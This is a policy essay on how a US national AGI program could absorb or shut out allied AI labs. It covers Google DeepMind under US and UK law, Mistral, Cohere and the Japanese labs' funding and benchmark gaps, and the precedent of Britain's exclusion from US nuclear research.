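Code is easy to move, and Google engineers already share much of it across the company. Know-how is harder to move, because a researcher who knows why a training run failed may never have written the reason down.

| Asset | Where it is | What Washington could do | What London could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | United States | Give Google orders, or pass a law to take it over | Review a new change of control |
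| Weights | Probably mostly United States | Order Google to use them for the program, and bar foreigners from them | Forbid a transfer, if it acts in time |
| Code | Shared across Google | Much the same as for weights | Much the same as for weights |
| Staff and know-how | London, California and elsewhere | Hire them, or cut off their access | Offer them reasons to stay |
| Compute | Probably mostly United States | Claim priority over other users | Control only what is in Britain |

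### What Washington could order Google to do

Washington's most obvious tool is the Defense Production Act. Title I of the Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. This power covers services as well as materials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), so the government could plausibly order Google to train a model for it. The Act doesn't let the government simply seize the model weights. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

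In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. The latest extension (Congressional Record, 2026) had moved the expiry date from 30 September, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described several ways Congress might handle the laws and funding that run out on 11 December, including another short extension.

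A lapse in the Defense Production Act wouldn't necessarily end the US government's power to place priority orders with Google. The Act also lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress revived it. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place new orders under some existing ones. If Google had already signed a suitable contract, the government might still be able to place orders under it.

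Four sections of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One lets competing companies make voluntary agreements to cooperate for national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. Trump used it in 2026 to bring weapons makers together over munitions shortages, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. A merger of AI labs could start the same way, with Google's consent rather than a compulsory order. Another permanent section shields companies from damages for obeying orders under the Act. If the program's orders forced Google to break a contract with a customer, that section would help Google in an American court, but a British court wouldn't have to respect it.

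The administration could easily describe frontier AI as a defence need. Levin (2025), in written testimony to Congress, traces how the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence grew to include energy, critical infrastructure and homeland security. In October 2026 the Energy Department put $42 million of the Act's funds into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). But forcing an unwilling company to hand over its most valuable product would be much more likely to end up in court than funding a willing one. The Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 and then blacklisted the company instead, so nobody has tested whether the Act allows such compulsion.

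A pending House bill would allow Title I orders only in a declared emergency. The committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by August. It might not protect Google much, because the president could declare the emergency himself.

If Google refused and the president tried to take over its AI division without a new law, Google could cite a strong precedent against him. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could grant that authority, but the government would have to pay Google fair compensation for what it took. I expect Google would negotiate long before a seizure, since the government is a large customer and can also put pressure on it through antitrust cases.

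### How far American powers reach into Britain

The Defense Production Act counts certain British businesses as domestic sources, a label that concerns who can receive money and does not give the US government power to command them. Levin notes that Congress added certain British and Australian businesses in the defence act for 2024; before that, only businesses in the United States and Canada qualified. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* ties the label to Title III, the part of the Act that provides for loans, purchases and subsidies.

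So Washington might be able to subsidise Cohere in Toronto or a DeepMind facility in London as domestic sources, if they met the other conditions, but that status wouldn't oblige either to accept a contract. Mistral and the Japanese labs aren't domestic sources, so it could be slightly easier for the program to pay for work in Britain or Canada than in France or Japan, if it wanted to leave some researchers where they were.

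Washington can give orders to DeepMind's parent, so it doesn't need direct power over the London company. If Google's chief executive in California agrees to move a project, he can tell DeepMind to stop working on it. Without a British order to cite, the London directors couldn't object that British law forbids this.

US export controls reach further abroad than the Defense Production Act and don't depend on its renewal. American technology generally stays under US export rules after it leaves the country, so the rules would still cover weights trained in Iowa and stored on a server in London. The Commerce Department could also bar DeepMind's foreign staff, including those in California, from new Gemini models by using the deemed-export approach it took in June 2026. Google would probably comply within hours, as Anthropic did.

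A US export order would be very effective at excluding Google DeepMind's London staff from a national AGI program, since it can stop a British researcher from seeing a model's weights. It would not help the US absorb those staff into the program, because it can't make that researcher explain how she trained the model.

### What Britain could block

Britain's main tool is the National Security and Investment Act 2021. It lets ministers review a deal, attach conditions to it, block it or undo it when they see a risk to national security. Buyers must notify the government before taking a large enough stake in a British company that does certain kinds of AI work. Ministers cannot use the Act to review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it covers only deals completed since November 2020.

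More importantly here, the Act also covers assets, including ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. It can cover an asset outside Britain if people use it for activities in Britain or to supply customers there. Gemini appears to meet both tests, even if every copy of the weights is in the United States.

Somebody must also gain control of the asset, for example by acquiring a right to use it or to direct how others use it. A contract that let American officials decide what Gemini was used for would probably count. Moving Google's own work to a more secure building might not, if Google kept all the rights. US government lawyers would therefore have a reason to describe the operation as an ordinary Google contract for as long as they could.

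Ministers can call in a deal they weren't told about up to five years after it takes place, provided they act within six months of learning of it. They can freeze the deal with an interim order while they investigate, which can take 75 working days, or longer if the parties agree. Anyone who breaks an order risks prison, and a company can be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was just over $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $20 billion. That would hurt, but Google might reasonably fear the US government more. It could also argue that an American order gave it a reasonable excuse for breaking the British one.

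In July 2022, the British government used the National Security and Investment Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The case shows that ministers will use the Act to block a transfer of intellectual property even when no company is being acquired. Later that year, they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of its stake in a Welsh factory, more than a year after Nexperia had taken it over. Britain is not publicly known to have stopped an American parent company from moving its own AI technology to the United States.

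The closest case involving an American buyer is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British chip designer, from SoftBank. British ministers intervened on national security grounds in April 2021, under an older law, and ordered a deeper investigation that November. Nvidia gave up in February 2022. But American regulators had also sued to stop the deal, so this is weak evidence that Britain could resist something Washington wanted.

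Britain also has export controls that cover electronic transfers of technology, but they would currently do little to keep DeepMind's models in the country. Frontier model weights aren't on the British control list as a category, and a general licence already lets companies send most listed dual-use technology to the United States. Ministers could add the weights by order, without a new Act of Parliament, and exclude the United States from the general licence. That would be a remarkable step against Britain's closest ally. It would also affect only technology still in Britain, so ministers would have to act before the transfer.

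Parliament can act quickly if it has to. In April 2025 it met on a Saturday and passed a law in one day that let the government direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was about to close the last blast furnaces in the country. It could pass a similar law for DeepMind, but without the owner's cooperation, DeepMind's London company would be less useful to the government than a blast furnace. Ministers would get the offices, some computers and employees who could resign, and Google could cut the building off from its network.

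### If Washington ordered the work into a cleared American facility

Suppose the US president ordered Google to do all its frontier training for a national program, inside an American facility that only people with security clearance could enter, and Google agreed before any British minister heard about it.

Google's engineers would first copy the weights to the new facility, or close off the servers already holding them, and withdraw everyone else's access. This could take a few days at most. Smaller models might keep running in Britain for paying customers, but having the hardware wouldn't give ministers a usable copy, because Google holds the passwords and encryption keys.

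The British government could respond with a call-in notice and an interim order. If the order arrived before the weights had been copied, Google would face conflicting instructions from two governments and would probably ask them to resolve the dispute themselves. Britain could delay the transfer only at this stage. Once the copying was finished, ministers could fine Google or restrict what it did in Britain, but they couldn't undo the transfer.

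Recruiting British staff would take longer, because the program would have to persuade them. It could offer very high salaries and access to the best models, and Google could tell people who refused that their jobs were ending. American visas and clearances would take months. A foreigner can't normally hold a full US security clearance, and the Limited Access Authorization that Harris and Harris want to expand doesn't cover top secret material. A British researcher who moved to New Mexico might therefore still be barred from the most important work.

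The British government couldn't forbid a DeepMind researcher to move to the United States. In the wartime nuclear project, Britain chose to send its scientists to America, but here Google would recruit them. Ministers could make staying attractive by offering money for a new lab, a secure British site or a quick start on another project. Some DeepMind researchers reportedly have contracts that stop them from joining a competitor for up to a year. English courts enforce such clauses only where they are reasonable, and a judge might find it unreasonable for Google to keep people idle after moving their work abroad. Ministers could also legislate to release researchers from these clauses.

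Staff who are neither British nor American would face the hardest choice. The program might accept a French or Canadian engineer but reject a Chinese or Iranian one, however skilled. Many foreign workers in Britain have visas tied to their employer, and the Home Office normally gives them 60 days to find a new sponsor after the job ends. If ministers did nothing, Britain could lose some of the people the program had rejected. Extending the deadline would be cheap and wouldn't require a dispute with Washington, so I think a British government should prepare that first.

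The London office would probably survive in some form, because DeepMind does a lot of work outside frontier language models, such as weather forecasting and biology, that the program might have no use for. Kahn (2025) reports that DeepMind planned to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, with Gemini directing the experiments. The laboratory could continue with an older Gemini model if the US government allowed it, but the London office would no longer help design the next one.

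If Google wanted to make large job cuts, British law would slow it down a little. An employer that plans to dismiss 100 or more people at one site within 90 days must notify the government and consult staff for at least 45 days before the first dismissal. Ministers could use that time to recruit people, but these rules would not let them block the dismissals.

Britain would therefore do better to bargain than to try to stop the move. It could offer not to use its investment powers, and to help vet and clear the London staff, in return for a secure site in Britain connected to the program. Researchers could then keep working on the frontier models without leaving the country. The Americans might accept to avoid losing the people who wouldn't move, or they might equally decide that the California staff already knew enough. How much Britain could get depends heavily on how much essential knowledge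 is only in London, which Google knows far better than either government.

### What the company's agreements suggest about its loyalties

The British government has an agreement with DeepMind, but it wouldn't help much in a crisis. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the AI Security Institute is to get "priority technical access" to DeepMind's frontier models, and British scientists are to get priority access to several research tools. The agreement lasts 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding. Demis Hassabis signed it, but the party to it is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

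DeepMind announced its role in the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's AI platform for science, a week after the British government published the memorandum. DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 of the department's national laboratories accelerated access to AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, and later to AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. The British memorandum lists the same four tools. Both governments were also to receive, or at least discuss, a version of Gemini for officials.

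DeepMind gave two governments much the same thing within eight days, as a company with customers in both places would, so neither deal shows that it has chosen a country. Several of the American laboratories do nuclear weapons work, so the Genesis partnership gives DeepMind a working relationship with the department that might well host a national program, but it doesn't move any London staff.

DeepMind once tried to loosen Google's control. For several years its leaders negotiated for a separate legal structure, partly because they didn't think a single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. The merger with Google Brain in 2023 gave Hassabis more power inside Google and made DeepMind much harder to separate from it. DeepMind has no independent board that could refuse an order from Google's headquarters in California.

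Britain couldn't easily buy DeepMind back either, even if Google were willing to sell. Another permanent section of the Defense Production Act lets the US government review foreign purchases of American businesses and block them on security grounds, and a large part of DeepMind has been an American business since the merger.

### Whether the London staff would go along

Some staff would object to a program run by the military. When Google bought DeepMind, it reportedly agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons. The 2024 staff letter asked Google to end its contracts with armed forces. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. That spring, about 300 DeepMind employees in London were reportedly trying to join a union, partly over military work.

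These numbers suggest that a sizeable minority objects, but we can't infer from them how many would refuse to join a national program. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job at the frontier of your field. Some who didn't sign might still refuse to move their children to another country. The signatories object to military work as such, so they might be just as unwilling to join a British defence project. A civilian lab would have a better chance of hiring them.

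People have also been leaving DeepMind for reasons unrelated to governments. David Silver, one of its best-known researchers, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, which hopes to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company took on six more "cofounders" in September 2026, four of them from DeepMind. He also describes a wider wave of departures to rival AI companies, which has contributed to a perception that DeepMind is struggling.

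This is partly encouraging for Britain, because it shows that senior DeepMind people will leave Google and stay in London if somebody offers them enough money and an interesting problem. But most of the money came from abroad. Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the $1.1 billion investment round that valued Ineffable at $5 billion in April, and Ineffable gets its computing power through a partnership with Google Cloud. A US national program that took over Google's data centres could leave Ineffable without chips, and the British government would have no more power to order them back than it has over DeepMind's chips.

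Unlike DeepMind, Ineffable is a British start-up that no American company has yet bought. If the program or one of its contractors tried to take it over, the buyer would very likely have to notify the British government first, and ministers could block the sale before any technology moved. The law that gives them this power did not exist when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but it covers the companies that DeepMind's former staff are starting now. It wouldn't stop an American buyer from hiring a company's researchers one at a time instead of buying the company.

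## Whether Mistral, Cohere and the Japanese labs could continue alone

If a US program excluded them, Mistral, Cohere and the Japanese labs could probably stay in business, but none of them could train a frontier model with the money and chips they had in December 2026. Mistral comes closest, but its best model scores less than half as high as the leading American models on a widely used index. No American company owns any of these labs, so the US government couldn't take them over through a parent company, as it could with DeepMind. It would have to influence them through their chip supply, investors or staff.

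### Mistral's owners, chips and government

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and ASML, which had paid €1.3 billion for 11% of the company in 2025, invested again, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). The round's investors together bought about a seventh of the company, so Samsung's new stake must be smaller.

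Americans own a good deal of Mistral too. The Tribune's *Frances Mistral AI raises record USD 3.49 billion Series D* lists Nvidia, BlackRock funds and the private equity firm Advent among the investors, and American venture capital firms led Mistral's early rounds. But no full breakdown of the shares is public, and nothing suggests that these investors could outvote the other shareholders. The US government could perhaps pressure an American fund to sell its shares or vote a certain way, but that wouldn't give the government Mistral's staff or control over what they build.

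European governments have put some money into Mistral. According to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*, the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round, and its backers include the European Commission, the Danish investor Novo Holdings and the Spanish bank Santander. Luxembourg also invested, and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, has been a shareholder since the early rounds.

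Mistral's computing is located in Europe but relies on American chips. It borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris, which will reportedly hold 13,800 Nvidia chips, and has committed another €1.2 billion to one in Sweden. The Paris chips would be less than half a percent of the 3 million that Leicht thinks an allied frontier project needs. Mistral also rents computing, though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wants to stop. Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* quotes him as planning to "fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves", with owned compute growing "around 100% in the next five years". The Paypers takes this to mean that owned capacity will double. Doubling in five years would be very slow for an AI company, so he may have meant that Mistral will own close to 100% of the computing it uses.

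Either way, Mistral needs Nvidia to keep selling it chips, and the French government couldn't do much about a US export ban.

The French government can do more to stop a takeover. A buyer from outside the EU needs the finance minister's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive field, such as AI research. If the company is unlisted, the buyer also needs approval to go above 25% of the voting rights. France has used this power against American buyers. In 2020 it refused to let Teledyne buy Photonis, which makes night-vision components, and in 2023 it stopped Flowserve from buying Segault, which makes valves for nuclear submarines.

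### How far Mistral is behind

Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 in early October 2026. It scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests of AI models. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that this was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, but lower than the scores of open models from four Chinese companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 on version 4.3 of the index in late September.

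Later that month Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests. On the new version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 58 again while Large 4 fell to 26, according to Artificial Analysis's *Mistral* page in early December. The change of tests alone widened the gap from 20 points to 32. The October preview scores 25 on the new version. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. PYMNTS doesn't give the index version, but if it was version 5, as it probably was, Large 4 was 39 points behind.

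The old tests probably made the trailing labs look better than they were. In version 5, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the private tests and how much from the practical tasks.

Raschka (2026) calculates that Mistral's Large 4 scores 40.6 out of 100 for knowledge work and 31.7 for general questions, but only 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Coding and science are the skills that would help a lab speed up its own research, so these low scores look bad for Mistral's chances of catching up. But the coding tests are hard for everyone. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 25.7% on the main one (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

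Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Downing reports that the model's strongest independent result was on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is selling it partly to businesses worried about losing access to closed models. A bank with that worry may not care much about a 32-point gap, especially since the index mostly tests work in English, but a government that fears an American military advantage would care a lot.

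We also can't tell from the index how many months behind Mistral is, because a point may be easy to gain at one level and very hard at another. The index doesn't show whether Mistral is behind because it lacks chips, data or skill. If it mainly lacks chips, public money could fix that as long as the United States allowed the sale. More chips would help less if Mistral's researchers don't know how the Americans train their models.

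### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

In April 2026, Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, once seen as Germany's answer to OpenAI, and the two companies signed the merger agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

Cohere's existing shareholders would own about 90% of the merged company, according to a German newspaper report cited in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. They include Canadian funds and a Canadian public pension manager, but also the American chip and cloud companies Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Salesforce. The merged company is reportedly worth about $20 billion, which would make Cohere's part worth roughly $18 billion. Investors had valued Cohere at $6.8 billion in August 2025. Either the June cutoff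 and similar worries have made a non-American supplier much more valuable, or the $20 billion figure is optimistic.

The merger with Aleph Alpha brings Cohere contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, but not a second team working towards the frontier. Aleph Alpha left the race to build ever-larger models in 2024, and its founder argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Cohere's own models are also for practical business use. Command A, from 2025, could run on two GPUs, so a hospital could use it while keeping its records in the building. If Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in October, every Cohere model that Artificial Analysis had tested must have scored below 38 on the old version.

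Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind Lidl, is providing Cohere with $600 million and will host Cohere's systems on its own cloud. Cohere and Aleph Alpha's *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) describes the money as "structured financing", which often includes debt or special repayment rights, so Cohere may not be free to spend it like ordinary share capital. A German cloud would protect Cohere from an order to an American cloud company, but its chips would probably still be American.

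Canada has paid for American infrastructure too. In December 2024 it promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing, which Cohere planned to use at an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. Investors backed by the Canadian government may add another $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026), though this is only a press report so far. The German government plans to be a major customer.

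The Investment Canada Act lets ministers review foreign investments of any size on national security grounds, and block them or order the investor to sell. In 2008 Canada used a different part of the Act to stop the American company Alliant Techsystems from buying MacDonald, Dettwiler's space business. After the merger, an American buyer would probably need Germany's approval as well. Cohere (2026) also promises governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty, which might make a sale even harder.

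### Sakana, Preferred Networks and SoftBank

The Japanese labs are further from the frontier than Mistral, and they are very different from one another.

Sakana AI raised about $135 million in November 2025, at a valuation of about $2.65 billion. Its investors include Mitsubishi UFJ, Japan's largest bank, Nvidia, several American venture capital firms and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel's small stake probably means American officials already know what Sakana is working on, though it doesn't give the US government control of the company.

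Sakana, a small lab, can get good results with little compute by combining models that others have already paid to train. In 2025 it published a method for getting several models to work on the same puzzle, and found that models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek solved more together than any of them did alone. If the US program withdrew the American models, Sakana would have to combine weaker ones.

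Preferred Networks has Japanese industrial shareholders and designs its own AI chips, which other companies manufacture. In 2024 it ordered advanced chips from Samsung, so an American ban on Nvidia sales might hurt it less than the other labs. But its models are small. Its largest PLaMo model in 2024 had 100 billion parameters (individual weights), a tenth as many as Mistral Large 4.

SoftBank has much more money than Mistral or Cohere. Its telecoms company had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2025, and its subsidiary SB Intuitions published a model with more than 400 billion parameters in 2024. According to Downing's account of the October rankings, no Japanese model that Artificial Analysis had tested was close to overtaking Mistral's Large 4.

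The Japanese government has mostly paid for computing. In 2024 it promised SoftBank up to ¥42 billion for AI data centres, and a program called GENIAC has helped Sakana and Preferred Networks pay for chips. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much bigger plan, in which the government would provide about ¥1 trillion over five years to help a new company build a model with about a trillion parameters. SoftBank and Preferred Networks would be among the companies involved. Mistral released the weights of a model that size in October 2026, so the Japanese model may not be very impressive by the time it is ready.

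Under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, foreign investors must notify the government before buying into companies in sensitive sectors, which include much of the software industry. Ministers can then order them to change or drop the deal. In 2008 they stopped a British hedge fund from doubling its roughly 10% stake in J-Power, an electricity company. They could presumably also stop an American contractor from buying Sakana.

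Their hold on SoftBank is less useful, because so much of its money is in the United States. SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion. SoftBank would lose far more from a fall in OpenAI's value than it could gain from SB Intuitions. If Washington asked it to support a merger of the American labs on good terms, it would have a strong financial reason to agree.

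### Their money against American spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results.

| Money for the allied labs | Amount | Time the four companies need to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's September 2026 round | $3.5 billion | 42 hours |
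| All the money Cohere had raised by April 2026 | $1.6 billion | 19 hours |
| Reported further investment in Cohere | $3 billion | 36 hours |
| Sakana's November 2025 round | $135 million | Under 2 hours |
| Japan's reported five-year plan | About $6.4 billion | 3 days |

The comparison is a bit unfair to the allied labs, because most of the American money goes to data centres that serve customers, and some of Amazon's goes to warehouses. A national program would get only part of the total, but even a tenth would give it about twenty times as much to spend in a year as Mistral raised in its September round.

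Sales wouldn't close the gap either. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026, but that money has to pay for staff, serving customers and building data centres. Even if Mistral spent everything it raised in September on one training run, it couldn't afford the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading run in 2028.

### Whether they could follow a secret program

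Labs behind the frontier can avoid paying for every discovery again by reading published research, hiring people from the leading labs, starting from open models, or distilling a leading model by training their own on its answers. They also save money by knowing which ideas worked, since a leading lab has to pay for the failed experiments too.

This used to keep the followers quite close, at least on the older tests. In July 2026 the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index were within three points of one another, and the third was Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). In August Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with only 27 billion parameters, had scored 52, the same as one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models. The leader then scored 63. But on version 5 of the index, according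 to 杨, the best open models with released weights scored 32, against 58 for Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights.

A secret US program would take away most of the help that allied labs get from American research. It would publish little, and it might not sell its best models, in which case nobody outside could distill them. Its researchers couldn't take what they had learned to allied labs. Those labs might not know how far behind they were, because nobody outside could run the program's models on public tests. Any foreign staff the program rejected could help these labs, but what the staff knew would slowly go out of date.

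Chinese open models might fill part of the gap. Mistral already offers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own platform. Mensch argues that this doesn't make Mistral dependent, because customers' data stays on its servers. But he warns that Chinese labs could change how often they release new versions and China could restrict exports. He says Mistral has to keep training its own models so it can promise customers better ones next year.

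Another reason not to count on China is that its labs may themselves depend on American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of distilling Claude through thousands of fake accounts. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, a closed American program would slow them as well, and Mistral would have less to learn from them. If they mostly rely on their own research, Mistral and the Japanese labs would still have good models to learn from, though those models would come from the country the US program was trying to beat.

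How quickly the labs would fall behind depends mostly on whether AI has started to speed up AI research. If progress still comes mainly from people running experiments, Mistral could use public methods and more chips to stay close enough behind for its models to remain useful for years. If the program's models do much of the research, each new model would help build the next, and outside labs would have no access to those models.

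### Whether Washington would gain by absorbing them

Washington would gain little technology by absorbing Mistral, because it can already download Large 4. It would mainly gain experienced researchers and some European data centres. It might also want to stop Mistral from publishing models that anyone, including China, can use. But absorption would only stop future releases, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Hiring thirty of Mistral's best researchers would be cheaper than buying the company, and the French government couldn't block the hiring.

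An excluded Mistral could continue as a supplier, but it wouldn't be a power centre, because it can't train frontier AI and needs American chips to grow. It would be unusually independent for a supplier, since Washington couldn't switch off Large 4 on a French company's servers. A merger of the American labs might also send Mistral many customers who had lost access to American models or feared that they would. The extra revenue wouldn't be enough to make it a power centre. European governments would have to spend far more than they have so far and get the chips as well, or frontier progress would have to stall long enough for Mistral to catch up.

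Washington would have less reason to absorb Cohere. Cohere knows how to install AI inside banks and government departments without sending their data elsewhere. A military program could use that skill, but Washington could buy it under a contract and avoid a takeover that Canada or Germany might block. If the US program excluded Cohere, the company would remain a supplier. It could also survive more easily than Mistral, by installing other companies' models instead of training its own, as Aleph Alpha did.

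Sakana and Preferred Networks would also be suppliers to the US program at most. The program might want Sakana's researchers for their ideas about getting more from less compute, and it could easily approach them through In-Q-Tel. It would have less use for Preferred Networks' chip designers if it already had Google's.

SoftBank matters to Washington more as an investor than as a lab. A merger that took over OpenAI would have to buy out SoftBank's shares or give it a stake in the new program. SoftBank will have put about $65 billion into OpenAI once its latest investment is complete. Even if Washington only returned that money, SoftBank would receive about ten times the budget of the Japanese government's reported five-year plan. In theory that could pay for a serious lab in Tokyo, but SoftBank borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI and would have to repay its lenders. It would also still need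 Washington's permission to buy the chips.

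## What happened when the United States shut its allies out of nuclear research

The atomic bomb program is the closest precedent for a US program that takes in allied scientists and later cuts off their governments. Britain, Canada and a handful of French scientists contributed to the wartime work, but in 1946 Congress barred sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and France did in 1960, while Canada never built one.

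### What Britain and Canada gave and got

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. The British government set up a bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, in 1941. Roosevelt suggested that year that the two countries work together, but Churchill preferred to keep the more advanced British project separate, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017).

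Within a year the Americans had overtaken Britain. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger. That winter the Americans began to withhold information. British officials considered building a bomb alone and found that a uranium plant could cost £50 million, and that the whole effort would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel and probably wouldn't produce a bomb before the war in Europe ended. They advised the government to approach the Americans again before proceeding alone.

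Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, and Britain merged its bomb program, Tube Alloys, into the American one, the Manhattan Project. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Britain also let the US president decide its share of any postwar commercial benefits.

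The promise to share information had three levels. Members of a new Combined Policy Committee and their immediate technical advisers would share everything. Scientists would share research with people working on the same part of the project. The committee would approve arrangements for sharing information on the design and running of large plants case by case, so the Americans could withhold the industrial knowledge that Britain would most need later. The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian, C. D. Howe. Canada hadn't signed the agreement, but it was supplying uranium and hosting a joint research laboratory in Montreal.

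Nineteen scientists from the British project went to Los Alamos, where some led groups. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and disliked the arrangement, gave the British limited roles so that none of them would see the whole design. No British scientist could enter the American plutonium plants.

The consent clause did operate once. *The Nuclear Certificate*, the introduction to a collection of British cabinet papers, recounts that on 1 July 1945 Churchill initialled his approval for using the bomb on Japan, without consulting his cabinet. Britain's representative formally agreed at a committee meeting in Washington three days later. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) criticises historians for treating the bombing as a purely American decision, since British leaders explicitly agreed to it. Because Churchill didn't hesitate, we can't tell whether a British refusal would have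 stopped Truman.

### How the cooperation ended

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a memorandum at Hyde Park promising full nuclear collaboration after the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt told almost nobody about it and died seven months later. When the British raised the memorandum in June 1945, American officials couldn't find their copy. Somebody had apparently filed it with naval papers because "Tube Alloys", the code name for nuclear research, sounded like ship parts.

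Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed in November 1945 to replace the consent requirement with "prior consultation". They also promised "full and effective cooperation", but a longer memorandum limited this to basic science. By April 1946 Truman was saying he had no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The law was mainly about who would control nuclear technology inside the United States. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a struggle between the Army and scientists who wanted civilian control and open research. The scientists got a civilian commission, but late changes added heavy penalties for spreading secrets. Britain was therefore shut out partly because of an American domestic argument, much as allied users were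 in June 2026. Most members of Congress had never heard of either wartime agreement.

British scientists still in America abruptly lost access to papers they had written days earlier. In May 1947 the congressional committee on atomic energy learned that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and its members were furious. Britain formally gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for limited technical information.

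Two presidents had signed agreements with Britain, but the Senate had not approved a treaty and no American law backed the agreements. A secret promise to let an ally into a national AGI program would be at least as fragile.

### Whether exclusion made Britain build a bomb

Attlee's ministers formally decided to build a British bomb on 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act took effect. There is good evidence that Britain was already moving towards building one, though some accounts conclude that the Act caused the decision.

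In 1943 Churchill's scientific adviser told the Americans that Britain wanted nuclear weapons after the war. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British program, thought the idea of an independent deterrent was well established by then. In December 1945, a month after Truman promised cooperation, British ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. According to the historian M. R. D. Foot, they ordered a uranium plant in October 1946. A British government history, *What's the Context?* (2022), concludes that the January 1947 meeting "formalised what many had assumed" since Hiroshima.

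British ministers also had reasons to want their own bomb that American cooperation wouldn't have removed. NATO didn't exist yet, so Britain had no guarantee that the United States would defend it. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Attlee wrote in November 1946 that Britain could get on without the Americans and would if necessary.

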